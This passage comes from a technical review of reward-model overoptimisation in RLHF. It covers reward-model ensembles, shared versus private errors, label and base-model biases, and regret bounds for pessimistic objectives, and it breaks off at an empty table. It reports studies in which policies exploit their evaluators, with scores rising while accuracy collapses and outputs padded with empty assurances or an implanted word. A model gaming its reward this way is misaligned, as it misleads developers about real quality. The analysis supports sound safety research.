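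The team did not ask people to rate the lists or the longer summaries, and some readers may prefer them. The evidence that the policies exploited errors is that these features went far beyond the preference data while all the reward models kept rewarding them. The measurements also cover only the mean of the members' scores. A minimum or a variance penalty could have helped if one member had scored the exaggerated outputs much lower than the others, but the team reports that the members agreed.

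### Retraining on fresh comparisons (2025)

Both 2023 studies kept their reward models fixed while the policy changed. Developers can instead collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward models on them. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much with this retraining.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining, again with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimisation was never eliminated. Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

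Retraining addresses a weakness that ensembles do not, because it exposes the reward models to the responses that the policy has learned to produce. But new labels help only to the extent that they are correct. Annotators who favour long answers would favour them in every round, and a gold-model experiment cannot detect this bias.

### Four evaluators and an answer key (2026)

School mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can measure true quality without another reward model. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used GSM8K, a set of such problems, to test whether language models could replace the answer key during training. An evaluator model read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

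At first this worked almost as well as training on the correct answers. The accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that evaluated its own solutions rose from about 30 to more than 90 per cent. But with further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times and included empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

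The researchers then replaced the single evaluator with four: the Qwen3 model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. These models came from different developers, so they differed more than reward models that vary only in a random seed. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities, so a low probability from one evaluator could reduce it sharply. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth assigns it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had assigned it about 0.31. A plain average of the probabilities would be about 0.75.

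The ensemble reward was smoother, but the same late collapse in accuracy followed. The policy found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly even though the answers were wrong. The reward was still increasing when accuracy fell, so only comparing the answers with the answer key revealed the failure.

Giving the evaluator a small number of correct answers worked better than adding more evaluators. When the researchers included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10 per cent of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout extended training. With 1 per cent, it declined only slightly. An outside measure of quality like this is called an anchor.

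The experiment covers one policy and one kind of problem, and the evaluators were small general-purpose models rather than reward models trained on preferences. Accuracy had already fallen when the researchers used one of them, SmolLM, as the only evaluator. They also tested only one way of combining the scores, and taking the strict minimum might have delayed the collapse. But the result does not depend on a gold model or a language-model judge, so the collapse is harder to dismiss than most evidence in this field.

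### Which rule chooses best? (2026)

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, under assumptions they describe as mild, averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the resulting policy's reward and its ideal value in proportion to 1/√n. Four reward models would therefore leave half the gap that one leaves. But averaging does not shrink an error that all the reward models share, so the result cannot hold where such an error affects the choice of response.

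In measurements, ensembles help less than they would if their members' errors were independent. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared a single reward model with a panel of four from three model families. Averaging the four reduced error variance by about 39 per cent with each of two policies, whereas independent errors of equal size would have reduced it by 75 per cent. They used a Llama-based reward model from outside the panel as a stand-in for true quality. That model's own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel, so the real benefit may be somewhat larger.

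In the same comparison, the ensemble reduced overstatement more than it improved the choice of response. Overstatement is the amount by which the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality. When the policy picked the best of 32 responses, moving from one reward model to four cut overstatement by 33 per cent for one policy and 46 per cent for the other. The gap in quality between the chosen response and the best available one fell by only 10 and 16 per cent.

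In a more careful experiment, Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five judges on GSM8K, where they could check answers exactly. SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million parameters, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The researchers set the weights and penalties on separate problems and kept 120 for the final test. The six methods were the mean, the minimum, a mean with an uncertainty penalty, the judge that had done best on those separate problems, weights chosen to minimise the estimated variance of the combined error, and CARE, which tries to correct for influences common to the judges. The counts below correspond to the published rates.

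| Rule | Correct solutions chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Variance-minimising weights | 13 |

The two conservative rules beat the mean by one problem, but no rule differed from the mean by more than chance could explain. Only 44 of the 120 problems had a correct solution among the 32 candidates, and even the best rules failed to choose one in 31 of those 44.

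Compared with a single judge, averaged over the five possible choices, the mean of all five judges raised the share of correct choices by 0.028 (95 per cent interval 0.003 to 0.058), or between three and four more correct solutions in 120 problems. It also reduced overstatement of quality by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139). Of the alternatives to the mean, only the variance-minimising weights did not overstate quality more than it did. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty both did.

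The comparison covers only one task and one weak generator, which solved only about 3 per cent of the items. With so few correct solutions, a real difference between the rules could easily go unnoticed. The comparison also tests only selection from a fixed set of candidates, whereas Coste and colleagues found the clearest advantage for conservative rules in reinforcement learning, where the policy can keep moving towards whatever the judges overrate.

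## Why can agreement among reward models hide an error they share?

A bias shared by every reward model in an ensemble raises all their scores without increasing their disagreement. This is how Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles could agree in rewarding lists and copied text. Afrin and Shihab turn this observation into formulas for how much accuracy extra models add and how much disagreement among models can reveal.

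### Shared and private errors

Suppose J reward models score a response of true quality q, all on the same scale and from the same zero point. Member j's score is

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ,

where c is the shared error, identical for every member, and uⱼ is an error private to member j. Both change from one response to the next and average zero. The derivation assumes that all these errors are independent of one another and that the private errors have the same variance, Var(u).

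The mean score is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the private errors. Averaging leaves c untouched because every member contributes the same c. The private errors partly cancel, so ū has only 1/J of the variance of a single private error. The variance of the mean's error is therefore

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Now subtract the mean from one member's score. Both q and c cancel, which leaves uⱼ − ū. Disagreement is the average of the squares of these differences, the same variance that UWO penalises. Its expected value is Var(u) − Var(u)/J, or

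(J − 1)/J · Var(u).

This formula does not include the shared error. The table shows three ensembles of five members. Each member's error has a total variance of 2, but the ensembles differ in how much of that variance is shared and how much is private.

| Shared variance | Private variance | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
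| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 1.84 |

The ensemble with the least disagreement has the least accurate mean. A developer who knew that each member's total error variance was 2 could subtract to find the shared part, but measuring the total requires knowing the true quality. Without that knowledge, an expected disagreement of 0.16 is equally compatible with a shared variance of 0, 1.8 or 180.

### How many members an ensemble is worth

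Let ρ be the shared fraction of a member's error variance, Var(c) / [Var(c) + Var(u)]. It is also the correlation between the errors of any two members. The mean of J such members is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

members with independent errors. This number is the ensemble's effective size. At ρ = 0.5, five members count as 1.67 and a hundred count as 1.98. The effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, which in this case is 2.

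Afrin and Shihab's panel of four reward models had an effective size of 1.56 on one policy's responses and 1.49 on the other's, which corresponds to a ρ a little above 0.5. Pairs of reward models built on the same base model, DeBERTa, had an effective size of only 1.09 to 1.16. These estimates are rough because they rely on an outside reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Afrin and Shihab compared two such outside models and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the two must be a poor measure of quality on open-ended prompts.

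Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), as Afrin and Shihab summarise it, applied the same formula to nine leading language models used as judges, drawn from seven families. The nine judges amounted to about two independent votes, which implies a ρ of about 0.44.

Correlation measures how the errors of two ensemble members are related, so it does not determine how often all the members fail together. Chen proved this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which Afrin and Shihab also summarise, for models whose answers are either right or wrong. For example, suppose three judges are each wrong half the time and no two of them have correlated errors. All three are never wrong together if the number of wrong judges is always even, but they are all wrong a quarter of the time if it is always odd.

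### What the scores cannot identify

The formulas for disagreement and effective size assume that shared and private errors are independent. Afrin and Shihab also prove a more general limit that does not need this assumption.

Write eⱼ for member j's whole error, so that its score is q + eⱼ. Choose any function h that gives each response a number and averages zero over the possible responses to a prompt. Now define a different true quality and different errors:

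q′ = q + h, and eⱼ′ = eⱼ − h for every member.

Since q′ + eⱼ′ = q + eⱼ, every member gives every response the same score as before, so the mean, the minimum, the variance and anything else we could calculate from the scores are unchanged. But the error of the ensemble mean has changed by h. The same scores are therefore compatible with different true qualities, and we cannot determine from the scores which is right.

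Suppose h is positive for long answers and negative for short ones. All five members of an ensemble may prefer a long answer because the extra text helps the reader, or because they all overrate length. A developer who has just corrected a length bias would see the same scores in both cases. The proof holds for any number of members, so adding more would not help the developer distinguish the two cases.

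The developer cannot rule out a shared error from the scores alone, though this doesn't mean that one exists. To learn more, the developer needs either an anchor or an assumption about how errors arise. CARE, one of the six rules that Afrin and Shihab compared, relies on assumptions and models true quality and the judges' common influences as separate hidden variables. It can separate them if its assumptions hold, but the scores alone cannot fully confirm those assumptions.

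### What search does with the error

Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a developer keeps the candidate with the highest mean score out of K, its expected overstatement is at most

√(2v · log K),

plus any constant that the ensemble adds to all responses to that prompt. The proof assumes that the mean's error z is sub-Gaussian, which means that its extreme values are no more likely than those of a normal distribution with variance v would suggest. Formally, the average of exp(λz) must not exceed exp(λ²v/2) for any λ.

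The chosen candidate's error cannot exceed the largest error among the K candidates, so it is enough to bound the largest. For any positive λ, exp(λ · largest error) is no greater than the sum of exp(λz) over all K candidates. The average of that sum is at most K · exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

expected largest error ≤ log K/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v · log K). This bound holds even if the candidates' errors are not independent. A similar argument shows that the expected loss of quality relative to choosing the best candidate is at most twice this bound.

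If the errors are normally distributed, v is Var(c) + Var(u)/J. If both variances are 1 and there are 32 candidates, the bound is 3.72 for one reward model, 2.88 for five and 2.63 for infinitely many. With 1,024 candidates, the bound for five models rises to 4.08, which is higher than the bound for one model with 32 candidates.

The actual overstatement can be much smaller than its bound. In simulations with normally distributed errors, average overstatement was at most 56 per cent of its bound, and average quality loss was at most 12 per cent of its bound, across 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates.

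The assumption about extreme errors is harder to satisfy than it looks. In the earlier example of a quirk in one response in a thousand, if every member awards the quirk 7 undeserved points and makes no other errors, the variance of the mean's error is only about 0.05. Using that variance as v would give a bound of 0.82 for 1,000 candidates, but the expected largest error is about 4.4, so a valid v would have to be far larger than the variance.

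The bound also applies more readily to best-of-n sampling than to reinforcement learning. It covers a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the assumption about extreme errors holds at every step, given everything the search has already found. Afrin and Shihab state that this condition can fail when a policy keeps changing during training.

### Errors that come from the labels

The members of an ensemble can share an error because they all train on the same comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured the preferences of reward models and language-model judges, and analysed the training data of widely used reward models to find where those preferences came from. The models preferred structured responses in 89.5 per cent of cases and verbose ones in 60.1 per cent. Across all the biases in the study, their preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations.

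Preference labels can favour a feature even if the labellers dislike it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned "AI", often irrelevantly, while the rest were poor and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst.

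In 41 per cent of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12 per cent only the rejected one did. With human labellers, the figures were 36 and 1.3 per cent. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79 per cent of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning against that reward model raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19 per cent to nearly 100.

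The researchers also tried WARM's weight averaging. The share of answers mentioning "AI" still approached 100 per cent, and it rose faster than with the two other robust reward models they tested. The simplified model of Ramé and colleagues predicts that averaging will not remove a feature that every run learns. The two other methods held the share to 59 and 67 per cent, but the quality of the answers improved much less.

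When Hahm and colleagues mixed such pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, 5 per cent of the pairs were enough to produce about as much amplification under best-of-n as the original dataset.

Another test used four public reward models unrelated to the experiment. All four preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Yet best-of-n selected more answers with "AI" as n grew, because the policy's good answers were the ones that contained the word. Each reward model could score quality correctly and still help the unwanted feature spread. Combining the four would presumably not have helped, since they all preferred the same answers for their quality.

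The effect depended on the link between the word "AI" and answer quality. When the researchers trained a policy whose answers with and without "AI" were about equally good, best-of-n did not increase the share mentioning it. When the answers with "AI" were only slightly better, the share rose from 11 to 33 per cent at n = 16. The researchers built these links deliberately and leave open whether ordinary training produces them.

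### Errors that come from the base model

Reward models also inherit preferences from the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading open reward models with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scoring words that psychologists had sorted by meaning. Compared with reward models built on Meta's Llama, those built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher and words about individual achievement, such as "success", lower.

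The pretrained Gemma and Llama models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words. To rule out the preference data as the cause, the researchers trained new reward models from both, using identical data and settings. The gap between the reward models was widest early in training and then narrowed, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The same number did not close the gap between either of these reward models and those built on Alibaba's Qwen.

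The question about the greatest thing ever has no correct answer, so these differences are not errors in themselves. The tests also used mainly single words, whereas reward models normally score whole responses. Still, the results show that training on the same preferences does not erase the base model's influence. Five reward models built on Llama could all share its leaning, and their scores would then agree on it. Adding models built on Gemma would produce disagreement, but the scores would not show which side was right.

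### How alike are the errors of unrelated models?

Choosing ensemble members from different developers should make their errors less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how alike models' errors are on two public leaderboards, by counting how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had picked the same wrong option. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if models chose among the wrong options at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

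Shared origins explain only a small part of this agreement. On the larger leaderboard, the predicted rate was still about 40 per cent for two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures. Sharing a company added 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 8. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that answer a wrongly marked question correctly would count as sharing an error.

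A third test is closer to reward modelling because it used numerical ratings. Twenty language models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. If a reward ensemble had errors this similar, five members would be equivalent to 1.38 independent ones, and adding more members could not raise that number above 1.53. But the human ratings were subjective, and any quirk in them would appear as an error shared by all the models.

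Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, report the same trend using a different measure. Their measure compares the agreement between two models with what we would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

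similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for how much probability each model gives to each option. If the trend continues, developers who replace an ensemble's members with better models may make the members' remaining errors more alike.

In the same study, nine judges marked the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. Yet the Llama model did better when the same questions came with answer options, getting 51 per cent right against the small Qwen model's 41 per cent. So judges may share errors with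 the policy they mark as well as with each other.

These studies cover general language models, mostly on questions with known answers. The correlations could be higher or lower for reward models that score open-ended responses.

### Biases common to five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including some of the highest-ranked available. Three came from Skywork, which trained them by the same procedure on different base models. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one built on DeBERTa.

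Besides length, the researchers tested how the models treated doubt and flattery. For doubt, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer and measured how much less often the model preferred that answer to a wrong one. For flattery, they added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions the model could otherwise answer, and counted how often the model then preferred the user's answer.

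| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is padded | Change when it expresses doubt | Prefers the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | −9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 points | −30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 points | −23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 points | −22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 points | −27.1 points | 31% |

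The models in an ensemble of all five would probably disagree about padded answers, but the four newer ones would all tend to penalize them. A developer who used only those four might take their agreement as a sign that the length bias was gone, when it had reversed.

All five models penalised doubt, but similar averages do not prove that they err on the same questions. Published figures for multiple-choice mathematics problems show that the four newer models mostly do. The researchers compared wrong answers stated plainly with the same answers expressed with doubt. A reward model should score the doubtful version higher, but these four did so in only 1.8, 3.3, 5.6 and 0.7 per cent of cases. Even if those cases never overlapped, they would total 11.4 per cent, so all four models must have scored the confident wrong answer higher in at least 88 per cent of cases. Taking the mean or the minimum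 of their scores would not have corrected the choice in those cases.

The models agreed less on a set of general-knowledge questions. The Allen Institute's model preferred the doubtful version of a wrong answer 63 per cent of the time, while the other four did so 6 to 31 per cent of the time. An ensemble can therefore share an error on one kind of question and disagree on another.

The flattery figures allow for more difference among the models' errors. If the errors were independent, all five models would prefer the user's wrong answer on only about 1 per cent of questions. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, they would all do so on about 24 per cent. These estimates are rough because the researchers tested each model on the questions it could answer and did not report how often the models failed together.

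### What more diverse members can remove

The usual advice is to build ensembles from more diverse members, and the formulas support this as a way to reduce reward hacking. If training the members differently turns a shared error into private ones, averaging can shrink those errors and disagreement can reveal them. In the middle row of the earlier table, making all of the shared variance private would cut the variance of the mean's error from 1.2 to 0.4.

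A member whose errors differ from the rest can be worth adding even if it is much less accurate. If four members' errors each have a shared component with variance 1 and a private component with variance 1, their mean has an error variance of 1.25. Adding a fifth member with a fully independent error would lower that variance as long as its own error variance was below 11.25, more than five times the others' variance of 2. Opposite errors can cancel more effectively than independent ones, as they might if an ensemble combined DeBERTa, which rewards padding, with the newer models, which penalize it.

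Ensemble members with independent errors are hard to find. Using different base models removes some of the errors inherited from pretraining, but it won't correct a preference present in all the training labels. Collecting new labels from a different group of people would help with the first group's habits, but not with preferences both groups share. Even reward models with no bias toward a feature can make it more common if it tends to appear in the policy's better answers, as the test with the four public reward models showed.

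Diversity also gives less assurance than it seems to. Suppose three reward models each approve 10 per cent of bad responses. If their errors are independent, all three approve a bad response only 0.1 per cent of the time, so their agreement is strong evidence that a response is good. But suppose 5 per cent of bad responses have a flaw that none of the models can detect, and the models' other errors are independent. Each model still approves 10 per cent of bad responses, but all three now approve about 5 per cent, fifty times as many. Testing the models one at a time would not reveal the difference. The developer would have to count how often all three approve responses known to be bad, and the models' own scores cannot identify those responses.

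## What do the proofs for pessimistic objectives guarantee?

An ensemble scores each response with a few reward models that fit the comparisons. Theoretical work on pessimism considers every reward function in a chosen class that fits the comparisons well enough, and proves that the resulting policy cannot be much worse than any policy the data cover. These proofs come closer to a certificate than any experiment with ensembles, but they depend on assumptions about the reward, the labels and the data, and a bias in the labels violates one of them.

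### The argument for a linear reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features:

r(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y),

where φ is the list of features and θ* the unknown weights. For a language model, φ is usually what the pretrained network computes before its last layer, so learning the weights amounts to training only a reward model's head. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the true reward.

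The method starts with the weights θ̂ that make the recorded choices most probable. It then asks which other weights the data leave open. Let Σ be the average of ΔΔᵀ over the comparisons, where Δ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two compared responses. The distance between two sets of weights,

√[(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ)],

is then the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the score gaps they assign to the compared pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie within a distance f of θ̂, where f is proportional to

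√[(d + log(1/δ)) / n] / γ

for n comparisons. All weights within that distance form the confidence set. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves f. The factor 1/γ depends on how large scores can get: it is about 5 if they lie between −1 and 1, and about 150 if they lie between −5 and 5. When one response nearly always wins, the outcome tells us little about how much better it is.

A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest average reward over the confidence set. For a linear reward this has an exact formula:

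pessimistic value = θ̂ · (φ_π − v) − f · √[(φ_π − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π − v)].

Here φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses and v is a fixed reference point, needed because comparisons only give information about differences between responses. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as v. The square root is small if many pairs of compared responses differ in the same direction as φ_π differs from v. Suppose a policy's answers are 100 words longer than the reference point and otherwise alike, and length varies independently of the other features. The square root is then 1 if compared answers typically differ by 100 words, and 10 if they typically differ by only 10 words.

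The method picks the policy π̂ with the highest pessimistic value. Its regret is the amount by which its true reward falls short of that of some comparison policy π*. If the true weights are in the confidence set, π̂ earns at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the pessimistic value of π*. That value in turn lies at most two penalties below what π* really earns: one for the possible error in θ̂ and one for the amount subtracted. So

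regret ≤ 2f · √[(φ* − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ* − v)],

where φ* is the average feature vector of π*. The right-hand side depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy. It does not depend on π̂ or on any strange responses that an optimiser might find, and this is what pessimism adds. Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four responses in which maximising the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 however many comparisons there are, while the regret of the pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

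### A penalty that tracks coverage

Nobody can run this method directly on a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the usual KL penalty for leaving the reference policy could replace it, since the penalty keeps the policy near the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that the KL penalty is too weak for this purpose and use one based on the chi-squared divergence instead.

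The chi-squared divergence measures coverage. Let C be the average, over a policy's own responses, of π(y given x)/π₀(y given x). For the reference policy C is 1. For a policy that gives only one kind of response, which the reference policy produces one time in a thousand, C is 1,000 if the relative frequencies within that kind stay the same. The chi-squared divergence is (C − 1)/2. If e is the reward model's error on a response, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

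average of |e| under π ≤ √(C · average of e² under π₀).

A reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's responses is therefore also fairly accurate on the responses of any policy with a small C. The KL divergence gives no such bound, because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio.

The best policy under a chi-squared penalty is

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · max{0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β},

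with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The weight grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. Take the quirk from the first section, which appears in one reference response in a thousand and inflates the score by 7β. The KL penalty let it spread to just over half of all responses. With the same β, the chi-squared penalty lets it spread to 0.8 per cent. The penalty would hold back an equally rare response that really was better by 7β just as firmly.

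An example from Huang and colleagues shows why this can still be a worthwhile trade-off. The reference policy has four possible responses, two of them very rare. The developer knows that one of the rare responses is excellent and the other bad, but not which is which. With 1,000 comparisons and the probabilities below, the chance that neither rare response appears in the data is about 14 per cent. Both possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the developer may pick the wrong one. The last two columns are for that case, with β = 0.05.

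| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Learned reward | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.3% | 99.4% |
| Common and bad | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rare and excellent | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 95.7% | 0.6% |

The average true reward is 0.25 for the reference policy, 0.02 with the KL penalty and 0.50 with the chi-squared penalty. With a β of 0.1, the KL policy in this example would give the decent response 87 per cent of the time. But Huang and colleagues have a more elaborate construction in which no choice of β makes the KL policy perform well.

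Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the exact solution of the KL-regularised problem, so that β · log(π/π₀) takes the place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. The new method replaces log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀), a change to one line of code. If β suits the comparison policy, the regret is at most of the order of

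V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n),

where C is the comparison policy's coverage, R the range of the true reward, V a bound on the reward differences that the policies can express and |Π| the number of policies in the class. The factor e^(2R) is about 7 for a range of 1 and about 22,000 for a range of 5. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how regret falls as data accumulate than for calculating a figure that a developer could quote.

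### Pessimism when choosing among samples

Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness as the KL penalty. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the reward model as given and let ε² be its average squared error against the true reward on the reference policy's responses. They prove a regret bound in which the term for missing a good response shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of samples, while the term for choosing an overrated response grows as √n · ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at n = 100 and 0.5 at n = 2,500. Even with the best n, worst-case regret shrinks no faster than ε^(2/3).

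Their alternative samples from the chi-squared policy. It draws n responses to estimate λ, then draws more and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, max{0, (r − λ)/β}. The parameter β, rather than the number of samples, now controls how greedy the choice is. With a well-chosen β, the regret is at most a constant times √C · ε, however large n becomes. For any method, there is a problem on which the regret is at least a quarter of √C · ε, so no method can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

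In a test on GSM8K with a public reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not fall. The theorem's guarantee is slightly weaker than this result, because it only sets a lower bound, and a method that starts well above that bound may still decline towards it.

### Comparisons from other models

Chi-squared preference optimisation assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset, which is often untrue in practice. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot see. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption by applying worst-case optimisation to an ensemble of policies instead of reward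 models. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each, using low-rank adapters. It then corrects the policies to a common scale and weights each response by the lowest probability that any of them gives it.

Splitting the data among the ensemble's members makes their sampling errors independent. If each member had an even chance of overrating a response, five members would all overrate it only about 3 per cent of the time. The proof uses this independence to show that, with enough members, the lowest estimate rarely exceeds the true value.

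The guarantee covers only a finite set of prompts and responses, with a separate entry for each prompt-response pair. The regret bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses. The theorem sets the number of ensemble members at 3.5 · log(|X| · |A|²/δ), rounded up, for |X| prompts and |A| responses, which gives 84 members for 1,000 prompts, 1,000 responses and δ = 0.05. In the experiments, two or three members were enough to stop the decline that DPO showed. For two of the models, adding more made results worse because each member then had less data. The large-scale runs also used a token-by-token approximation of the rule in the theorem.

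On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, PEPO beat the initial Llama model 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.7 per cent for chi-squared preference optimisation. On Mistral the figures were 87.2 and 82.8 per cent. These results use each method's best training epoch. They suggest that the ensemble is useful in practice, but the theorem does not explain why so few members suffice.

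Hahami and colleagues note that other work makes the reward model itself pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a reward model to be pessimistic and report that a policy can then maximise the model's score on a summarisation task without a KL penalty. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) penalise responses whose internal representation lies far from those of the reference policy's responses. They measure how far with the Mahalanobis distance, which has the same form as the square root in the linear method's penalty, and show that the resulting objective is equivalent to a pessimistic one within that representation.

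### What the guarantees assume

| Method | Reward or policy class | Labels | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence set | True reward is linear in known features | Bradley-Terry choices based on the true reward | Any source that covers the comparison policy |
| Chi-squared preference optimisation | Class contains the ideal policy under the penalty | Bradley-Terry choices based on the true reward | Drawn from the reference policy |
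| Inference-time pessimism | Any reward model | None, but the error against the true reward enters the bound | Drawn from the reference policy |
| PEPO | Every prompt and response has its own entry | Bradley-Terry choices based on the true reward | Any source that covers the comparison policy |

Assuming that the reward is linear in fixed features is a strong assumption. If the features miss a distinction that matters, no choice of weights gives the true reward. More data then shrink the confidence set around the best available approximation, and the formula for f does not account for the gap between that approximation and the true reward.

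A larger class is more likely to contain the true reward, but it weakens the bound. If the class has one policy for every possible setting of 7 billion 16-bit weights, the logarithm of its size is about 78 billion, so with 100,000 comparisons the term √(log|Π|/n) is about 880. A regret bound that large is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Real networks probably behave as if the class were far smaller, and theorists have sharper ways to measure its size, but none of these papers gives a number for a language model.

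Even when all the other assumptions hold, the guarantee is only that the chosen policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. The data always cover the reference policy well when it wrote the responses, so the chosen policy should never be much worse than the reference policy. If good answers are one in a thousand, a policy that gives only those has C = 1,000, and the bound on how much better it can be than the chosen policy is about 32 times as loose as for the reference policy. A developer also cannot calculate C for the ideal policy without knowing what that policy is. Huang and colleagues need C to choose the best β in their 2024 method, and they say that it is unclear how to do so from data. Choosing β without knowing C gives a bound proportional to C instead of √C.

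### Labels that favour length

The remaining premise, that labels come from the true reward, matters most for a developer who has just tried to remove a bias. We can work out what happens without this premise by changing only the labels in the linear argument.

Suppose two of the features are quality and length. The true reward is quality, but annotators choose according to

quality + c · length.

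This label reward is also linear in the features, so the theorem still applies, but it now describes the label reward. The confidence set contains that reward with probability 1 − δ and shrinks around it as comparisons accumulate.

The distance between the label reward and the true reward is c · s, where s is the typical difference in length between compared responses. Since θ̂ lies within f of the label reward, it lies at least c · s − f from the true one. The confidence set therefore excludes the true reward as soon as

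c · s > 2f.

A larger bias, a wider range of lengths and more comparisons each make this happen sooner. We would normally want the last two, because they make up good coverage.

In the earlier example, annotators sometimes picked an answer because it was longer, which gave the longer answer a lead of 0.51 points over an equally good shorter one, when the true lead is zero. The table shows the approximate lead a developer would estimate from comparisons between such answers, and the lead a pessimistic objective would use with the shorter answer as the reference point.

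| Comparisons | Typical 95% interval for the longer answer's lead | Pessimistic lead |
|---|---|---|
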